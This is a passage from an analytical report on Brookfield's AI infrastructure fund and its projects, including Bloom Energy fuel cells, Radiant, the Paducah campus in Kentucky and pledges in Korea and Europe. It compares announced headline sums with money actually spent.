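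- Are customers bound for long enough? The answer depends on the length of each contract compared with the useful life of the asset, and on whether the customer can cancel if construction runs late. NIBC says missed completion dates are the most common cause of trouble in data-centre financing.
- Who bears the loss if a customer fails? That depends on how many customers have real guarantees. Governments could also take some of the risk, as they did for early offshore wind farms, but Infralogic found no comparable subsidy programme for AI.
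- Does on-site power deliver sooner at an acceptable cost? NIBC puts the wait for a new high-voltage grid connection in Europe at 5 to 10 years, so customers might pay well above grid prices to avoid it. The case weakens if equipment, permits or local opposition cause similar delays, or if emissions from gas-powered fuel cells become a reason to refuse permission.

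## What has been agreed and what has been built

Since early 2025 Brookfield has announced at least seven large AI infrastructure projects. Six have headline sums, which total almost $200 billion. The seventh, the computing company Radiant, was the only one clearly serving customers by December 2026; the others were plans, partnerships or framework agreements. Only Radiant and the Bloom Energy deal clearly belong to the fund.

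In the table, a dash stands for missing information.

| Project | Announced | Headline sum | Capacity | Named customer | Status | In the fund? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom Energy | October 2025, raised June 2026 | $25 billion | Up to 1 GW for the first $5 billion | None | Framework agreement | Yes |
| Radiant | November 2025 | – | – | None | Operating, with signed contracts | Yes |
| Paducah, Kentucky | July 2026 | Up to $100 billion | 1.8 GW to over 2 GW | None | Plan | Undisclosed |
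| South Korea | July 2026 | Up to $9 billion | – | Probably Naver | Plan | Undisclosed |
| France | Early 2025, raised 2026 | €30 billion | – | – | Framework agreement | Predates it; current mix undisclosed |
| Sweden | 2025 | SEK 95 billion | – | – | Plan | Predates it; current mix undisclosed |
| Qatar | Late 2025 | $20 billion | – | – | Partnership | Unclear |

### Bloom Energy's fuel cells

Bloom Energy makes fuel cells, which turn fuel into electricity without burning it. In October 2025 Bloom Energy and Brookfield announced that Brookfield would invest up to $5 billion to install them at AI data centres. The agreement, which RENX put at up to 1 gigawatt of capacity, became the fund's first deal. On 30 June 2026 the two companies raised the limit to $25 billion. Bafna, reporting for Reuters, quoted RBC Capital Markets analysts who thought the new sum was larger than the market had expected.

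Each cell contains a thin ceramic layer that works at several hundred degrees Celsius. On one side, natural gas and steam react to form hydrogen and carbon monoxide, while air flows along the other. Oxygen from the air passes through the ceramic as charged particles and combines with the hydrogen and carbon monoxide to produce water and carbon dioxide. The reaction also releases electrons, which flow through a circuit as electric current. Bloom sells the cells in modular units, so a customer can start with a few and add more. The units can run without a grid connection.

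Bloom calls this power "clean". That is fair as far as local air quality goes. Because nothing burns, the cells give off very little of the nitrogen oxides and soot that come from diesel generators, which matters to people who live near a data centre. On climate grounds the label is hard to defend. Most Bloom systems run on natural gas, which is mainly methane, and methane releases about 198 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of heat it contains. The emissions from a megawatt-hour of electricity are therefore:

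emissions = 198 kg ÷ efficiency

These fuel cells are typically 50–60% efficient, so they emit between 330 and 400 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, not counting any methane that leaks on the way to the site. An efficient gas power station emits about as much, and a coal plant more than twice as much. One gigawatt of fuel cells running all year would emit roughly 3 million tonnes.

Whether the cells reduce emissions depends on what they replace. They would make little difference if they replaced average US grid power. In France or Sweden, where most electricity comes from nuclear and hydropower, they would emit far more than the grid. The cells can also run on biogas or hydrogen, but Bloom Energy and Brookfield named no fuel and gave no emissions figures when they enlarged the deal.

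The cost looks manageable. At $5 billion per gigawatt and a 12% return, a 20-year contract would have to bring in about $670 million a year after running costs. If the cells ran at full output all year, that would be $76 per megawatt-hour, and gas at $4 per million British thermal units would add about $27. The total is roughly 10 cents per kilowatt-hour before maintenance. At that price, power for the H100 in the earlier example costs 15 cents an hour, while the chip rents for $2.70. Even if on-site power cost twice as much, a tenant would lose far less by paying the extra 15 cents than by leaving the chip idle while waiting for grid power. A five-year contract would weaken the case by raising the capital cost from $76 to $158 per megawatt-hour.

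It is harder to check whether on-site power arrives sooner, because the partners have not named a project. In October 2025 they promised to announce a European site by the end of that year, but they did not mention any site in the June 2026 announcement. Bloom had already installed hundreds of megawatts at data centres before the Brookfield deal, through partnerships with American Electric Power, Equinix and Oracle. The technology is therefore proven, but those installations do not count towards the deal.

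The companies gave no new capacity figure in June either. At the original price, $25 billion would buy 5 gigawatts, more than three times what Bloom had installed worldwide by October 2025. Bloom's product sales were $935 million in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, Bloom would need nearly seven years to supply $25 billion of equipment, although its sales had tripled in a year and could keep growing.

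Using the whole framework would also take up much of the fund's capital. If the fund supplied 10% of the money, co-investors another 10% and lenders the rest, the fund would contribute $2.5 billion, half of its $5 billion in confirmed commitments.

### Radiant and Ori

Brookfield announced a company called Radiant alongside the fund in November 2025. Radiant would run Nvidia chips using data centres, land and power that Brookfield already owned, according to *Brookfield is raising US$10B for AI infrastructure investments* (Balakrishnan, 2025). Its business is to lease those chips directly to AI developers, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Brookfield's AI Infrastructure Blitz Expands*.

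In February 2026 Radiant agreed to buy Ori Industries, a London company that rented out Nvidia GPUs. Ori resembled the neoclouds CoreWeave and Lambda but was smaller, and it leased space in other companies' data centres. Buying it gave Radiant a working business. PwC, which advised Ori, described the purchase as one of the first major deals to put infrastructure-fund money directly into owning AI factories. Radiant formally launched on 24 February, according to BriefGlance's *Brookfield Launches Radiant to Build Global AI Factories with $100B Fund* (2026).

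Radiant signed customers to contracts of more than five years within its first few months of operation. This is the best evidence so far that Brookfield can get the contracts its strategy requires.

However, Infralogic's account of these contracts does not include customer names, contract values or the number of chips. Outsiders cannot tell whether the payments cover the cost of the chips, whether the customers are large technology companies or AI labs with weak credit, or whether a stronger company has guaranteed the payments. Radiant's contracts therefore help show how long customers will commit, but not who bears the loss if a customer fails.

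Rashid wants Radiant to cover land, power, data centres and eventually chip manufacturing. Brookfield has some experience of the last, as its infrastructure business has jointly funded an Intel factory in Arizona since 2022. For Radiant, making chips would be a very large step beyond renting out GPUs.

### The Paducah campus

Paducah is the largest of the seven projects and one of the furthest from completion. In November 2025 the US Department of Energy invited companies to propose data centres and power projects for Paducah, a former uranium enrichment site in western Kentucky. On 29 July 2026 the department announced that it had chosen Brookfield to develop and operate a data-centre campus there, and NextEra Energy, a large US power company, to build and own the energy infrastructure.

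The Kentucky campus would have a capacity of 1.8 gigawatts, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). On its August earnings call, Brookfield put the capacity for computing alone at more than 2 gigawatts. NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The Department expects construction to finish in 2031, and operations are expected to begin in 2032, according to Mullick's *Brookfield, NextEra plan $100 billion Kentucky AI data center campus* (2026).

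The site's existing power and water connections are a clear advantage, since the old plant used about 3 gigawatts of electricity and 30 million gallons of water a day at its peak. West Kentucky Star's *$100 billion in private investment coming to Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant site* reported that the project would create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

#### Two different $100 billion figures

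The "up to $100 billion" for Paducah is separate from the worldwide total in Brookfield's *$100 Billion Investment Program*, the fund's launch announcement. The Paducah figure covers all private investment at that one site, including NextEra's power plant (BNN Bloomberg, *NextEra, Brookfield plan US$100 billion data centre at U.S. uranium site*, 2026). Brookfield describes the investment as "up to" $100 billion, while the Department describes it as "more than" $100 billion.

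The Paducah sum works out at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so it probably also includes the computing equipment, which tenants often buy themselves. Norton Rose Fulbright said this equipment costs four times as much as the buildings in AI data centres. At that ratio, the tenants' share could be around $80 billion, leaving about $20 billion for Brookfield, NextEra and their backers.

Brookfield has not disclosed whether the fund will invest at Paducah. The fund could not finance the project alone, because even with 80% debt, $100 billion of assets would require $20 billion of equity, twice the fund's target.

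Neither Brookfield nor the Department named a tenant. Brookfield's rule against speculative building prevents it from starting on most of the campus until customers sign, so the $100 billion depends on customers who may never sign.

#### Would other electricity users be protected?

A large data centre can raise other customers' bills if the local utility has to build power plants and lines for it and spreads the cost across all customers. Brookfield says the Paducah campus avoids this by supplying its own power. The Department also says the project's generation and storage would exceed the campus's needs, so surplus electricity could go to the regional grid and lower bills.

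The surplus may be small. Two gigawatts of gas generation would exceed the needs of a 1.8-gigawatt campus by only 0.2 gigawatts, and there would be no regular surplus if the computers alone need more than 2 gigawatts, as Brookfield's figure implies. The batteries can cover short peaks and outages once charged. When part of the gas plant is down for maintenance, the campus may need to draw on the grid or use less power.

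The claim that existing customers will not pay for the new equipment is more plausible, because NextEra will own it. If the campus opens late, uses less power than planned or closes early, who pays will depend largely on the contract terms. The local suppliers Big Rivers Electric Power Corporation and Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative will provide the wholesale and retail electricity service. When the Department announced the project, the Kentucky Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, still had to approve the power agreement. Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman who lobbied for the project, said local and state officials strongly supported it.

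Paducah is also a weak test of Brookfield's supposed advantage in power, because a different company will build and own the generation. The gas plant will also connect to the grid, unlike the behind-the-meter power that Bloom provides. Rashid presented the campus as an example of what sets Brookfield apart, but Brookfield's contribution was to win the site and assemble the partners.

### Naver's data centre in South Korea

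Two days before the Paducah announcement, Brookfield said it would invest up to $9 billion to expand an AI data centre in Sejong, South Korea. Its partners are Nvidia and Naver, a Korean internet company that already runs the site. BNN Bloomberg's *Brookfield to commit up to $9 billion* (2026) reported that Nvidia would invest $1 billion in Naver, and that Naver would pay for the rest of the project. The expansion will use Nvidia's AI factory platform.

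This project faces fewer obstacles than Paducah because it already has a data centre and an experienced operator. Naver will probably also be Brookfield's customer and sell computing capacity to others. But the partners did not announce a take-or-pay contract, which lenders would value far more than a partnership.

Sejong is also a good example of the circular financing that worries sceptics. Nvidia puts $1 billion into Naver, and the project then buys Nvidia equipment. If the fund takes part, Nvidia will be the project's supplier and an investor in both the fund and Naver. Still, Brookfield's side could contribute $9 billion, nine times what Nvidia puts into Naver, which supports the counterargument that outsiders provide most of the money in such deals. That argument would be stronger if Brookfield disclosed where the $9 billion would come from, since some of the fund's money is Nvidia's.

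### France, Sweden and Qatar

Brookfield made its French and Swedish pledges before it launched the fund in November 2025. In early 2025 it promised €20 billion for AI infrastructure in France, and in 2026 it raised the sum to €30 billion. At the launch, Balakrishnan reported that Brookfield was already working on projects worth up to $30 billion in the two countries.

The French plans include at least one specific site, at Escaudain in the north, where the government had set aside land for a data centre and selected Brookfield to develop it after a competition. As at Paducah, the state helped with the land, which can save a developer years. This help differs from a promise to buy computing capacity, which would give lenders income to rely on.

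Some of Brookfield's European AI investment also goes through Data4 rather than the fund. The fund may still join individual projects in France or Sweden, but neither of Brookfield's pledges there should be attributed entirely to it.

Brookfield has a $20 billion partnership in Qatar with Qai, a local AI company. Brookfield lists the partnership among its AI infrastructure deals, alongside those in France, Sweden, South Korea and Paducah. The projects on the list are at very different stages, and some began before the fund existed.

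### Headline sums and money spent

The French pledge is worth about $35 billion and the Swedish one about $10 billion at the exchange rates Infralogic used. Adding Bloom, Paducah, South Korea and Qatar brings the total to $199 billion, about twice the size of the programme, but this does not mean that the fund has exceeded its goal.

Several of the sums are upper limits, and they measure different things. The Paducah figure includes other companies' investments, the South Korean figure covers only Brookfield's share, and the Bloom figure covers only power. Some spending could also be counted twice. If Brookfield spent $1 billion on Bloom fuel cells for an AI factory in France, it would count towards both the $25 billion and the €30 billion. Such overlap is likely if the projects go ahead, because Bloom is the preferred supplier of on-site power for Brookfield's AI factories worldwide.

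Only the $25 billion for Bloom, an eighth of the $199 billion total, clearly belongs to the fund. Financing that total with 80% debt would take about $40 billion of equity, four times what Brookfield is trying to raise for the fund.

Brookfield's reported spending is much smaller. According to Brookfield Asset Management's *Fundraised a Record $77 Billion in the Second Quarter* (2026), its infrastructure arm invested $3.3 billion between April and June 2026. Of that, $1.7 billion went to a US home-broadband business and $1.0 billion to a US semiconductor factory, which leaves $600 million for everything else. The energy arm invested another $1.0 billion, all in renewable power. Brookfield listed no investments by the AI fund.

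The fund may have accounted for part of the $600 million, and it may have spent money in other quarters. If the whole $600 million was the fund's equity, it could have supported $3 billion of assets with 80% debt, or 3% of the programme.

There was little sign of faster progress in the autumn. Brookfield Asset Management's *Press Releases* list has no headline between 10 August and 6 November 2026 about a construction start, a new customer or a cancellation at any of the seven projects. The only AI infrastructure deal on the list is Nvidia's $500 billion financing plan, which is separate from the fund.

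Three months without news matter little for a campus due in 2031, but they matter more for Bloom, whose main attraction is speed. None of the headlines covered the European site that the partners had promised to reveal by the end of 2025.
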